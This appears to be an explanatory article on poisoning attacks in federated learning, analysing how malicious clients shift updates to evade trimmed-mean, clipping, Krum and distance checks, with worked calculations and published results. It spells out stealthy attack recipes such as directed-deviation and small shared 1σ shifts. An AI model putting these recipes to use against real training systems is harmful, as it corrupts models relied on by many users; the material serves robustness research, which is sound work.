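# Stealthy poisoning of weighted and trimmed-mean averaging in centralised federated learning

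## How a central server combines updates and what it checks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which merges them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, lists next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank among the deployed uses.

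The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly, and a client can send any list of numbers as its update. Poisoning means sending an update that damages the shared model, either by choosing the numbers directly or by training on doctored data. The defences described below all try to limit the harm by examining the updates the server receives.

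### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to a group of clients. Each client trains it on its own examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each lower the error on a small batch. The client then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and returns the difference, called its update. The server combines the updates using an aggregation rule, adds the result to the shared model and starts the next round. In some papers, clients return gradients or whole models instead. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that this choice makes no difference for the rules discussed here.

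In a given round, n clients send updates and the attacker controls m of them, so the attacker share is m/n. Each update has d coordinates, one per model parameter. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had d = 1,663,370. Honest updates differ because the clients hold different examples, and σ, the honest spread, is their standard deviation in one coordinate. When the server trims, it drops the b largest and b smallest values.

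Here, n counts only the clients in the round, not everyone enrolled. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that on mobile phones the population may be ten million or more, while the server picks 100 to 1,000 per round. In this setting, m varies by chance from round to round. A consortium of hospitals or banks may have tens or hundreds of clients, all of which take part every time.

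### Three ways to combine updates

By default, the server takes a weighted average of the clients' updates. If client k declares n_k training examples and the declared counts add up to N, the server multiplies that client's update by n_k/N and sums the products. It uses these weights because, when each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, the weighted average equals the step a central computer would have taken on the pooled data.

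Take one coordinate and three clients with 100, 300 and 100 examples, so that the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first two send 1 and 2. Together they contribute 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4. If the third client is honest and sends 1.5, the average is 1.7. If it sends −57 instead, the average is 1.4 − 11.4 = −10. For any target whatever there is a number that gets there, namely the target minus 1.4, divided by 0.2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case: if the rule is a fixed weighted sum with no zero weights, one client that knows the other updates can make the output any vector at all. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a participant that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction.)

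Moderate values can also distort an average, and they are harder to notice than extreme ones. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) had 5% of the machines in a digit-recognition test train on reversed labels, with 0 relabelled as 9, 1 as 8 and so on. Those machines followed the protocol and sent values of ordinary size. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but was 87.2% when the median of each coordinate was used instead.

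The trimmed mean is closely related to that median. For each coordinate, the server sorts the n values, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2b. Every client counts once, however many examples it declares. With the values 1, 2 and −57 and b = 1, the server drops −57 and 2 and keeps 1. This is much closer than the earlier −10 to the honest clients' average of 1.5, but it doesn't match that average because the server also dropped the honest value 2.

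One variant of the trimmed mean, which *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) named "mean around median", averages the n − m values nearest the median. In the example it keeps 1 and 2 and returns exactly 1.5. A stricter variant averages only the n − 2m values nearest the median. It is the second stage of Bulyan, which first selects plausible updates by distance. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) compared all three versions and reported that its attack behaved similarly against each, though the main experiments used the n − 2m version. Below, "trimmed mean" alone refers to the version that removes the extremes.

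Norm clipping scales down the whole update if its norm exceeds a fixed limit. The server multiplies each update u by min(1, limit/‖u‖), where the norm ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives this formula. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has norm 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), and an update of norm 0.7 stays the same. Clipping never lengthens an update or changes its direction. In the three-client example, a limit of 3 turns −57 into −3, and the weighted average is 0.8.

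The server could also throw over-long updates away. Sun and colleagues observe that the two policies amount to the same thing against an attacker who knows the limit, since that attacker will simply stay inside it. Either way, a client with weight n_k/N contributes at most n_k/N times the limit to the result, and m malicious clients of equal weight at most m/n times the limit. (The bound is only as good as the weights, and clients declare their own example counts.)

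In 2019 Sun and colleagues found that on a data set of handwritten digits, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds, and that a limit of 3 stopped their attack by 3.3% of clients with almost no loss of accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier found that on word prediction, limits low enough to stop the attack, combined with heavy random noise, also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its ordinary task. Both studies concerned attacks that plant a specific error. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attacks on overall accuracy can still do considerable harm when the norm is bounded. With 10% malicious clients on the image data set CIFAR-10, a defence called CRFL, which bounds the norm of the model, ended at 38.4% accuracy under one attack, compared with 73.7% for the method that Wu and colleagues propose.

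### What trimming guarantees

Trimming has something that most heuristics lack, a theorem. Yin and colleagues assume that every client holds the same number of examples, s, and that all the examples come independently from one distribution. They assume m ≤ b < n/2, so that the server trims at least as many values at each end as the attacker controls and still has some left over. And they assume that the expected loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount and so has a single lowest point. Under those conditions, after enough rounds and with high probability, the distance between the learned parameters and the best possible ones is at most of the order of

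b/(n√s) + 1/√(ns).

The first term is the error the attacker adds, and the second is the ordinary sampling error that any method would have with ns examples in total. With 100 clients, b = 20 and 100 examples each, the terms are 0.02 and 0.01. With 10,000 clients and the same proportion trimmed, they are 0.02 and 0.001. Recruiting more clients therefore greatly reduces the sampling error but leaves the first term unchanged, as long as the attacker share stays the same. More data per client does reduce the first term, which is (up to a constant) the trimmed share times the honest spread σ, because σ shrinks as 1/√s. If b is a fixed multiple of m, no rule can improve on how this rate depends on m, n and s.

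This guarantee rules out failures like the −57 one, but it depends on conditions that federated learning tends to break.

The assumptions of identical distributions and equal sample sizes are the first to fail in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues list unrepresentative client data and unequal amounts of it among the defining properties of the federated setting. When clients differ systematically, σ no longer shrinks towards zero as each collects more data, because even a million words from one keyboard user still reflect how that user types.

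Neural network losses are not convex. For smooth non-convex losses, Yin and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that in at least one round the model is close to a point where the loss is nearly flat. A model at such a point may perform well or poorly.

The condition m ≤ b is harder to meet when the server samples its clients. Suppose an attacker holds 10% of a large population and the server draws 100 clients per round. The number of malicious clients averages 10, but a binomial calculation shows that it exceeds 10 in about 42% of rounds. A server that sets b = 10 loses the theorem's protection in those rounds. It needs a larger b to reduce how often this happens, but then it discards more honest values.

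The short formula above leaves out the number of model parameters, d. The full bound carries a factor of d and assumes that the tails of the gradient distribution thin out at least exponentially. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommended the median and trimmed mean as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but described their dependence on d as not optimal. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that if the spread of honest updates is assumed only to be bounded in every direction, the worst-case error of coordinate-wise trimming grows as √d, a factor that better estimators avoid. For the digit network, which has 1.66 million parameters, √d is about 1,290.

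Finally, Fang and colleagues remark that the notation behind such rates ignores constant factors. It treats 1/√s and 100/√s as the same, though a user of the model would certainly notice the difference. Their attacks substantially raised the error of models trained with the trimmed mean without violating the theorem.

### Five checks, and what "stealthy" means

Clipping and trimming each check one aspect of an update. A server can examine five such aspects, which are easy to confuse because papers describe checks on nearly all of them as rejecting outliers.

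An update's length is the property that takes the least computation to check. A length check measures nothing else, so an update that points in exactly the wrong direction passes if it is short enough.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one update based on its distance from the others. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, and it adopts the update with the smallest total. The server counts only near neighbours because two colluding clients could defeat a rule that picked the update closest to all the others. One client would send a remote update to shift the centre of the whole group, and the other would send an update at the shifted centre.

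The trimmed mean and the median use the range of values in each coordinate, which reveals changes that a distance check misses. A typical honest update lies about σ√d from the honest mean, which for a million parameters is 1,000σ. Moving one coordinate by 300σ increases that distance by only about 4%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, give this weakness as the reason for Bulyan's second, coordinate-wise stage. A distance check can also detect updates that a range check misses. With fifty honest clients and normally distributed values, the largest honest value in a coordinate is usually more than 2σ above the mean, so an update that is 2σ off in every coordinate will mostly fall within the honest range, even though it lies twice as far from the mean as a typical honest update.

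The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) compare each client's parameters with the sum of all clients' parameters, exclude clients by a threshold and take a weighted average of the rest. That sum includes the malicious contributions. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so (0.6, 0.8) and (300, 400) get the same score, and a direction check needs to be combined with some control of length.

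The fifth aspect is the accuracy of the resulting model, which the server needs its own data to check. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes a server that applies one client's update alone, measures the resulting model's accuracy on a validation set, and flags the client if that accuracy is much lower than that of a model built from all the other updates. Fang and colleagues compute the aggregate with and without each client and compare the error or the loss. However, the server usually holds little or no data. Wu and colleagues show that early in training, accuracy poorly reflects the differences between clients' models, even with 100 test examples. They instead measure how well each model separates the classes internally, using one example per class.

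None of these checks runs by default. Bhagoji and colleagues note this about the accuracy and distance checks, and in some systems the server cannot run them at all. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, protects clients' privacy but also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that clients could in principle prove cryptographically that their updates respect a length limit, but that doing so efficiently was an open problem. Some schemes can now compute distances or cosines under encryption, with considerable overhead. The 2026 protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues lets outsiders verify the filtering within minutes at the scale they tested, but its server still receives every client's parameters unencrypted.

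An update is therefore stealthy only with respect to a particular check, at a particular threshold, that it passes. The first form of the targeted attack tested by Bhagoji and colleagues succeeded completely against weighted averaging, but both the accuracy check and the distance statistics would have exposed it, so they had to design the stealthy form specifically to pass those two checks. When Baruch and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their attack went undetected by all existing defences, they meant the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, so the claim does not extend to tests of the finished model. A server can always tighten a threshold until the attack fails, but at some point it begins to reject honest clients with unusual data.

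Trimming works on each coordinate separately, so it may drop a client's value in one coordinate and keep it in the next. Because it never accepts or rejects a client as a whole, "passing" has a slightly looser meaning here. It means that enough of the malicious values survive trimming, or push out enough honest ones, to move the result.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attacker tries to change the model's output only on chosen inputs, for instance making it label certain green cars as birds, so testing overall accuracy is little help against this attack. The two attacks call for different defences, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the other.

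Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted poisoning is worse. Sun and colleagues chose to study targeted attacks because a general loss of accuracy is easier to detect, and Baruch and colleagues found disruption alone "not very interesting" because the server would notice and respond. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider untargeted poisoning the more severe threat because it can cripple the model for everyone. Untargeted attacks seem harder to detect and stop than the first two groups suggest. A collapse in accuracy is obvious, but a loss of a few points is hard to detect when there is no clean run for comparison and clients' data are heterogeneous. Detecting a drop also doesn't identify which clients to remove.

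The attacker can corrupt the training data on its clients (data poisoning) or write the update directly (model poisoning). Model poisoning is more powerful because honest training on bad data cannot produce every update vector, and most untargeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' catalogue use it. Every attacker considered here sees the shared model in each round, because the server sends it to the malicious clients as well as the honest ones.

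Attackers also differ in whether they know the server's aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr define four attackers, one for each combination. An attacker could plausibly know the rule because, as Fang and colleagues note, an operator may publish it to win trust. It is implausible that an attacker would know every honest update in a system designed to keep clients' data apart, and both papers assume this mainly to find out how much damage an attack could do in the worst case.

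Not seeing the honest updates is only a modest handicap for an attacker. An attacker with several clients can first train them honestly and use the results as a sample of what other clients will send. Baruch and colleagues estimate the mean and standard deviation (σ) of the honest updates this way, which works when the malicious clients' data resemble the rest and should work less well when data are heterogeneous. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, attackers who could not see the honest updates reduced accuracy by 45.6 points when they knew the server's aggregation rule and by 44.5 when they did not. In 2026, Lesaignoux and colleagues still include attacks from that paper among those they treat as representative. The only restriction all these authors keep is that malicious clients may not outnumber honest ones, because the server would then have no basis for deciding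 which group is the outlier.

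## How far a trimmed mean can be moved from within the honest range

A trimmed mean drops the b smallest and b largest values in each coordinate, regardless of who sent them. If the malicious values are all among the b smallest, the server removes them, but it also removes the b largest values, which come from honest clients. This lowers the average of the remaining values, even though none of them is malicious.

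### An example with ten clients

Suppose ten clients take part and b = 2. In one coordinate the eight honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The two malicious clients both send 0.5. The server drops the two 0.5s and the honest 1.2 and 1.4, then averages the six values from 0.6 to 1.1 to get 0.9.

Sending −100 instead of 0.5 still gives a trimmed mean of 0.9, because the server drops the two values either way, whereas a plain average would fall to −19.2. Any pair of values at or below 0.6 has the same effect. Values closer to the middle have a smaller effect, so two 0.8s give 0.93.

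Lowering one input to a trimmed mean never raises the result. An attacker who wants the lowest possible result therefore lowers every value it controls until the server drops them all, after which lowering them further has no effect. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that any malicious value that survives trimming lies between the smallest and largest honest values. A malicious value above every honest one would be among the top m values, and since m ≤ b the server would drop it. The result therefore always stays inside the honest range.

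Both facts require b to be at least m. With three malicious clients among the ten and b still 2, one malicious value survives trimming, however extreme the attacker makes it. If all three clients sent −600, the result would fall by about 100. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that a server that trims too few values has no guarantee. The proof uses a case where every honest client sends 0 and every malicious client sends 1.

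In the ten-client example, the attack shortens the step by a tenth. The honest values have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the shift is 0.44σ, and how much it matters depends on the size of the honest mean relative to σ. If every value were 0.95 lower, the honest mean would be 0.05 and the trimmed mean −0.05, so the parameter would move in the wrong direction.

### The shift for normally distributed values

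The same reasoning gives a general figure if the honest values follow a normal distribution. The numbers below are calculated here for a large group of clients, not taken from any of the papers. For every 100 clients, 20 are malicious and b = 20.

If the attacker puts all the malicious values below the honest ones, the server drops them, along with the top 20 of the 80 honest values. What remains is the lower three quarters of a normal distribution, cut off 0.674σ above its mean. The average of a standard normal distribution below a cut-off z is −φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. Here that is −0.318/0.75, so the trimmed mean moves down by 0.42σ.

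Malicious values placed only 1σ below the honest mean look quite ordinary, since about 12.7 of the 80 honest values lie even lower. The server's bottom cut removes those 12.7 and 7.3 of the malicious values. The remaining 12.7 malicious values contribute −12.7σ to the sum. The 47.3 surviving honest values, which lie between −1σ and 0.674σ, contribute 80 × (0.242 − 0.318)σ, or about −6.1σ. Dividing the total by the 60 survivors gives a shift of 0.31σ. A plain average would have moved by 20/100 of 1σ, or 0.20σ.

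| Malicious values below the honest mean by | Shift of the trimmed mean | Shift of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.17σ | 0.10σ |
| 1σ | 0.31σ | 0.20σ |
| 2σ | 0.41σ | 0.40σ |
| 3σ | 0.42σ | 0.60σ |
| 10σ | 0.42σ | 2.00σ |

Up to a distance of about 2.1σ, the attacker moves the trimmed mean further than it would move a plain average. The reason is clearest in the first row, where the 20 malicious values are only 0.5σ from the middle and none are trimmed. The server now divides by 60 instead of 100, so each malicious value counts for more. Trimming limits the damage from extreme values but gives moderate ones extra weight. This matters for an attacker who must also pass a limit on distance and so cannot use the larger distances in the lower rows.

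The maximum shift rises with the attacker share. With b = m, it is 0.11σ at 5%, 0.21σ at 10%, 0.69σ at 30% and 1.09σ at 40%. When the share is close to one half, the server averages only a handful of the lowest honest values.

Trimming more than necessary helps somewhat. If 20 clients are malicious and the server drops 30 values at each end, the maximum shift falls from 0.42σ to 0.35σ. The median, the limiting case, moves by 0.32σ. "Mean around median", a variant that averages the n − m values nearest the median, moves by only 0.05σ when the malicious values are 3σ out, because it can discard them without also discarding honest values at the opposite end. But when they are 1σ out, it keeps them all and moves by 0.39σ, more than the ordinary trimmed mean.

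Trimming also works fairly well when honest values are normally distributed, but it can do worse when they are skewed. Suppose 60 honest clients send 0 and 20 send 1, as might happen with a parameter that matters only for a class of examples that few clients hold. The honest mean is 0.25. If 20 malicious clients send 0, like most honest clients, the server trims every 1 and returns 0, a shift of 0.58σ. A plain average would have returned 0.20, which is much closer to the honest mean.

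### Choosing the direction

Fang and colleagues built their 2019 attack on this asymmetry and call its objective "directed deviation". Let s_j be +1 if parameter j would increase in an honest round and −1 if it would decrease. Let w_j be the parameter's value after an honest round and w′_j its value after an attacked one. The attacker tries to maximise the sum of s_j(w_j − w′_j) over all parameters, which means pushing each one as far as possible in the opposite direction to honest training.

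Fang and colleagues first tried a version of the attack that maximised the deviation regardless of direction. Both this and the directed version produced high error rates against Krum, but the directed version did substantially better against the trimmed mean and the median.

The server trims each coordinate separately, so the maximisation splits into d problems like the ten-client one. In each, the attacker does best by putting all m malicious values beyond the honest extreme, on the side opposite to the honest direction. How far beyond the extreme they lie does not affect the trimmed mean, so the attacker can keep them just past it, where they are least conspicuous. Fang and colleagues use the same values against the median.

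An attacker who cannot see the honest updates has to estimate their extreme and direction from its own clients' honestly trained updates. For the extreme, Fang and colleagues assume a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of those updates. Under this assumption, with 80 honest clients, a value 3 to 4 standard deviations from the mean lies beyond all of theirs with a probability of 0.898 to 0.998. The estimate does not need to be very precise, since the attack already has nearly its full effect at 2σ (see the table above).

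Guessing the direction is harder. In the attack on a neural network, the attacker guessed it correctly for 76% of the parameters with 100 clients and 72% with 50. For the other parameters, the attacker pushes in the same direction as honest training. If all parameters counted equally, an attacker with a 76% success rate would have about half the net push of one who knew every direction.

### Measured effect on accuracy

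In the main experiments of Fang and colleagues, all 100 clients took part in every round, and 20 of them were malicious. The server set b = 20, the best setting it could hope for without outside information. Each client took one gradient step per round. The clients formed one group per class, and half of each class's examples went to its own group, which made the data moderately heterogeneous. The results are averages over 50 trials.

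The tests used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer) and a table of measurements for diagnosing breast cancer. The model was a neural network except in the first row, where it was logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The figures are the error rates of models trained with the trimmed mean.

| Data | No attack | Random noise | Reversed labels | Attack, partial knowledge | Attack, full knowledge |
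|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Breast cancer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

For the "random noise" column, each malicious client drew every coordinate from a normal distribution fitted to all the clients' honest values. The malicious updates were therefore about as spread out as honest ones but had no common direction, and they did little harm on four of the five tests. Reversed labels did only slightly more harm, except on CH-MNIST. Yin and colleagues also used reversed labels in the digit-recognition tests in which they found the trimmed mean robust, so this early evidence for trimming came from a type of attack that was weak on most of the tests here.

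CH-MNIST stands out with an error of 0.69, not far from the 0.875 that random guessing among its eight classes would produce. Fang and colleagues suggest that the number of input values per example affects the error, as it is highest for CH-MNIST and lowest for the breast cancer data. That may be right, but CH-MNIST also had a different network and far fewer training images than the other two image sets, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

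With full knowledge, the attack also raised the median's error from 0.13 to 0.29 for logistic regression on MNIST, from 0.06 to 0.32 for the neural network, and from 0.17 to 0.63 on CH-MNIST. The calculation for normal values predicts that the median moves less than the trimmed mean. The median did better than the trimmed mean in the first and third cases but worse in the second, so the limit on how far an attack can move the result in a single round is at best a rough guide to the final error.

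When the attacker designed its updates for the trimmed mean but the server used Krum, the error stayed at 0.14, the same as without an attack. Krum selects updates by their distance from one another, and an update that is 3σ off in every coordinate lies far outside the honest group. Getting past such a rule takes smaller shifts. Watching the training error would have revealed little, because it kept falling until training converged, with no sudden rise that might have prompted the server to go back to an earlier model. Even when the server kept the model with the lowest test error from the whole run, the error on the MNIST network was 0.12 if the attacker had partial knowledge and 0.18 if it had full knowledge, compared with 0.14 and 0.23 without this selection.

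Fang and colleagues also varied b, the number of values the server trims at each end. As b rose above 20, the attack did less damage, but the error without an attack rose slightly. The reduced damage agrees with the lower ceiling calculated above. The higher error gives an operator who has never seen an attack a reason to keep b small.

### Later measurements, and a comparison with plain averaging

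Later tests support the 2019 figures. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), the same attack by 20% of clients raised the trimmed mean's error on MNIST from 0.06 to 0.27. On CIFAR-10, the error under attack was 0.79. *XFED* (2026) tested the partial-knowledge form at the same attacker share and found that it lowered accuracy from 80.4% by 52.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 84.0% by 15.1 points on Fashion-MNIST. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) still includes the attack among the standard tests for a new defence.

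The 2025 experiments also included the attack against plain averaging. The table again shows error rates. HAR is a set of smartphone movement recordings, and Purchase is a set of shopping records. In the last row, each client holds examples of only four of the ten digits.

| Data | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, attack | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
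| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| HAR | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Purchase | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| MNIST, four digits per client | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Trimming helps in the first three rows, though less than one might hope. It does harm in the last two, and the harm is large in the four-digit case. The example with 60 zeros and 20 ones suggests why. When only a minority of clients has information about some parameter, their values lie at one end of the range, and a few malicious values at the other end are enough to make the server discard the minority's values, which plain averaging would keep. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but the explanation would also account for the trimmed mean's slightly higher error when nobody attacks.

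Plain averaging is still unsafe. In the same experiments, malicious clients that sent very large random vectors raised its error on MNIST to 0.90 but left the trimmed mean's error at 0.06. An operator has to choose a rule before knowing which attack will come, and an attacker who knows the server uses a plain average has no reason to stay near the honest range.

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* proposes to strengthen trimming by diluting the attack. The server picks the received update furthest from the extremes, adds copies of it until the number of updates has grown by half, and then trims as before. With 100 clients, it still drops 20 values at each end, but from 150 values instead of 100, so it discards a smaller share. Under the same attack, the error stayed at 0.05 on MNIST and reached 0.09 in the four-digit case.

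### What the guarantee allows

The attack can ruin a model without violating the theorem for the trimmed mean, because the theorem permits a great deal.

An intermediate result from Yin and colleagues gives explicit constants for the trimmed mean's error. For one coordinate, with 20% of values trimmed at each end, the trimmed mean differs from the true mean by at most the largest honest deviation plus 1.67 times the error of the honest average. With 80 normally distributed honest values, the largest deviation alone usually exceeds 2.5σ. The trimmed mean of normal values can actually be moved by at most 0.42σ, so the attack stays well within this bound. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* has a bound of the same form that also covers clients whose data differ systematically. In this setting, if every client's true mean is within D of the target,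 the differences add at most 2.33D to the permitted error.

The bound gets looser when it covers all the coordinates at once. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters. With that many parameters and b/n = 0.2, the attack term in the bound for the whole gradient is more than 22,000 times the honest spread in one coordinate, even before a logarithmic factor. A typical honest update is about 89 times that spread from the mean (the square root of 7,850). The bound would therefore allow an aggregate some 250 times further from the mean than a typical honest client's update.

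Later analyses are much tighter. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) limits the squared error to 2b(n − b)/(n − 2b)² times a bound on the squared honest spread, a factor of 0.89 in this setting. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proved that with b = m the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where

κ = 6m/(n − 2m) × (1 + m/(n − 2m)).

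With m = 20 malicious clients out of n = 100, κ is 2.67, so the shift can be at most 1.63σ. No aggregation rule can achieve a κ below m/(n − 2m), which is 0.33 here and corresponds to a bound of 0.58σ.

The trimmed mean reaches that lower limit. Its worst result is the average of the n − 2m lowest (or highest) honest values. If these make up a fraction p of all honest values, their average can lie at most σ√((1 − p)/p) from the honest mean, which is 0.58σ when p = 60/80. The example with zeros and ones reaches this bound exactly. So by this measure, no rule can do better than the trimmed mean when the server knows m, and its weakness against Fang and colleagues' attack isn't due to a flaw in how it trims.

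All these bounds limit how far the aggregate can be from the honest mean in one round. For the trained model, Allouah and colleagues bound the gradient, not the error rate. They show that after many rounds the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG², where G² is the average squared distance of the honest clients' gradients from their mean. With κ = 2.67, training may stop where the honest gradient is still up to 3.3G long.

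The theorem may not strictly apply to the main experiments of Fang and colleagues, which used heterogeneous data, and they found that error rates rose with heterogeneity. But *XFED* measured its loss of 52.4 points on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data. Clients with such data still send different updates, because each computes its update from a limited sample, and those differences give the attacker an honest range to work within. If all honest clients sent the same update, a server with b ≥ m would return exactly that update, whatever the malicious clients sent.

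## Small shared shifts that pass norm and distance checks

The attack of Fang and colleagues moves a trimmed mean but fails against a distance check, because its updates are about three times as far from the honest mean as typical honest updates. If all the malicious clients instead shift their updates by about 1σ in the same direction, they keep most of the effect on a trimmed mean, and their updates are no further from the honest mean than honest ones.

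### Distances in a million dimensions

Suppose a model has d = 1,000,000 parameters and honest updates vary around their mean with standard deviation σ = 0.01 in each coordinate. An honest update's squared distance from the mean is the sum of a million squared deviations that average σ² each, so its distance is about σ√d = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the deviations are independent, nearly every honest update lies between 9.98 and 10.02 from the mean.

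A malicious update equal to the honest mean plus σ in every coordinate is also 10 from the mean, so the difference shows only when the server combines the updates. Honest clients deviate in unrelated directions, so their deviations mostly cancel, and the average of 50 honest updates lies only about 10/√50 = 1.4 from the true mean. If 10 of the 50 clients are malicious, their shared shift does not cancel, and it moves a plain average by 0.2 × 10 = 2 and a trimmed mean by about 3.1 (0.31σ per coordinate, as calculated earlier).

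At 3σ the malicious clients would move the trimmed mean by 4.2, but each of their updates would lie 30 from the honest mean. An attacker who settles for about three quarters of the maximum effect can keep each update at a distance from the honest mean that looks normal.

The argument also holds when σ differs between coordinates. If coordinate j has spread σ_j, the typical squared distance of an honest update is the sum of the σ_j², and a shift of one σ_j in each coordinate has the same squared length. In real networks the deviations are also correlated, so honest distances vary more than in this example and a tight distance limit is harder to set.

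A server doesn't have the honest mean, so rules such as Krum use the distances between updates instead. In a million dimensions, two unrelated deviations of length 10 are almost perpendicular, so two honest updates are about √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 apart. The shared shift is also almost perpendicular to each honest deviation, so a malicious update is about 14.1 from every honest one. But the malicious updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero.

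Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the nearest n − m − 2 others, here 38. An honest update scores 38 × 200 = 7,600. A malicious one has nine neighbours at distance zero, so it scores 29 × 200 = 5,800. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it applies a malicious update in full, and the model moves by 10 instead of 2 or 3.

A limit on the norm does not help either. If the honest mean is 0.005 in every coordinate, it has norm 5, and a typical honest update has norm √(5² + 10²) = 11.2. Malicious clients that subtract σ from the mean send −0.005 in every coordinate. Their updates point in exactly the opposite direction to the honest mean, but their norm is 5, less than half that of a typical honest update, so clipping would not change them. A check on direction would catch this particular shift, because the malicious updates have a cosine of −1 with the honest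 mean, compared with about 0.45 for a typical honest update.

### How large a shift the 2019 attack allows

Baruch and colleagues showed early on that small changes are enough for an attack. They wrote that earlier work on attacks and defences had assumed that an attacker must change at least some parameters a great deal. In their attack, the malicious clients estimate the mean μ and spread σ of each coordinate, and all send μ + zσ, with the same z throughout.

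To choose z, they reason that the attacker should control the median. With m malicious clients out of n, this takes a further

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest clients whose values happen to lie beyond μ + zσ. Together with the malicious clients they form a majority, so the median is the malicious value. The attacker therefore takes the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, s is 26 − 24 = 2. The fraction is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

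This formula, from the preprint, contains a slip. The two values must come from the 26 honest clients, but about 4% of 26 is only one client. A reviewer of the version that Baruch and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, wrote the fraction as (n − m − s)/(n − m), which gives z = 1.43 for the same example.

The shifts in the experiments were larger than either formula allows. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, the attacker needs 14 honest values further from the mean than its own, so z is about 0.6 by the preprint's formula and about 0.36 by the reviewer's. Baruch and colleagues used z = 1.5 on MNIST and z = 1 on CIFAR-10. They explained 1.5 as leaving a margin for errors in estimating μ and σ, but they measured that margin from 1.75, the value of z when 48% of clients are malicious.

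The malicious values in these tests would therefore not normally have been the median. The attack still worked, because malicious values can move a trimmed mean without being the median. The formula is best read as a cautious rule of thumb, since an attack can do harm without satisfying it.

### What a shift of 1σ did to four rules

For CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with about a million parameters, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. They made 20% of the clients malicious, with z = 1. The falls they report (28%, 45%, 52% and 66%) must be percentages of that baseline, since accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%. The table converts them and adds the shift per coordinate, calculated for normally distributed values as in the previous section.

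| Aggregation rule | Calculated shift | Relative fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.20σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (n − 2m values nearest the median) | 0.51σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | up to 1σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | 20% |

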